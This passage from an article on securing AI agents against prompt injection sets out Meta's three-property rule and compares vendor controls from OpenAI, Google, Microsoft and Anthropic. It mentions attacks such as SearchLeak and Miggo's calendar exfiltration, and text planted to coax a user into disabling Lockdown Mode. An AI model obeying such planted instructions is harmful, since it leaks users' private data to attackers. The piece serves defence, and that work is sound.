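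- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta applies this to an assistant that manages email. Without A, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, which stops an attack at stage one. Without B, it has no private mail for an attacker to steal, so the attack fails at stage four. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients or must wait for a person to check the draft, which blocks stage five.

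Property C covers changes as well as communication, so the rule applies to an agent that could delete a calendar, a risk that Willison's test for data theft does not cover. An agent can also switch between configurations during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens the company's systems.

Limiting input to trusted senders protects less than it seems to, because a colleague can forward a stranger's email or paste a table from a website. Meta itself warns that the rule doesn't keep false information out of an answer.

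Meta says that if a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check must at least supervise the agent. This exception could easily become the norm, because nearly all the commercial agents that Adversa AI scored have all three. Supervision can also fail, as when Anthropic's testers missed more than 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they were shown. A developer who can remove one property therefore gets much more from the rule than one who adds an approval button.

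### What the four companies document

OpenAI has the most restrictive mode of the four. It introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations on 13 February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Deep Research and Agent Mode are off, and code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, can't use the network. Search results may be stale or missing. OpenAI says most people don't need the mode.

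According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer when the feature is on, and the feature doesn't affect Codex's network access. In organisations that manage their own workspaces, administrators choose which connected apps still work. OpenAI advises them against allowing any action whose result an attacker might be able to see. Creating a calendar event visible to outsiders, as in Miggo's attack on Gemini, would be one such action.

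A user with a personal account can turn the mode off for a single chat. An attacker could plant text to persuade her to do this, for example by claiming that a document won't load otherwise.

| Product and control | Stages it cuts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Workspace: no outside images, suspicious links removed, confirmation for some actions | 5 | Actions that need no confirmation |
| Chrome's agent: limits on sites, a pause before purchases and messages | 1, 4 and 5 | Planted text on a relevant site |
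| Microsoft 365 Copilot: sensitivity labels, known image and link routes blocked, user sends drafts | 4 and 5 | Unlabelled files and new routes |
| ChatGPT: check on exact web addresses | 5 | Small leaks, and features without the check |
| ChatGPT: Lockdown Mode | 4 and 5 | Wrong answers, and apps that stay connected |
| Claude Code: sandbox for commands | 4 and 5 | File tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it |
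| Claude Code: auto mode | 4 | Depends on a model's judgment |

The controls in Gemini and Copilot are less disruptive than Lockdown Mode because most people won't notice them, but they leave more routes open. Google can close a new route quickly with the central policies that Gavish describes, though only after somebody discovers it.

Anthropic's best result for auto mode is weaker evidence for the control than it seems. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09 per cent. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had very little to prevent. Attacks that often succeed against the model when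 permission checks are off would be a better test of the control.

Microsoft's record shows how narrow a deterministic guarantee can be. In July 2025 the company wrote that it had blocked data theft through images after a report from Rehberger, and that it looks for variants of each flaw it fixes. Less than a year later, the SearchLeak attack sent email titles out of Microsoft 365 Copilot in an image URL.
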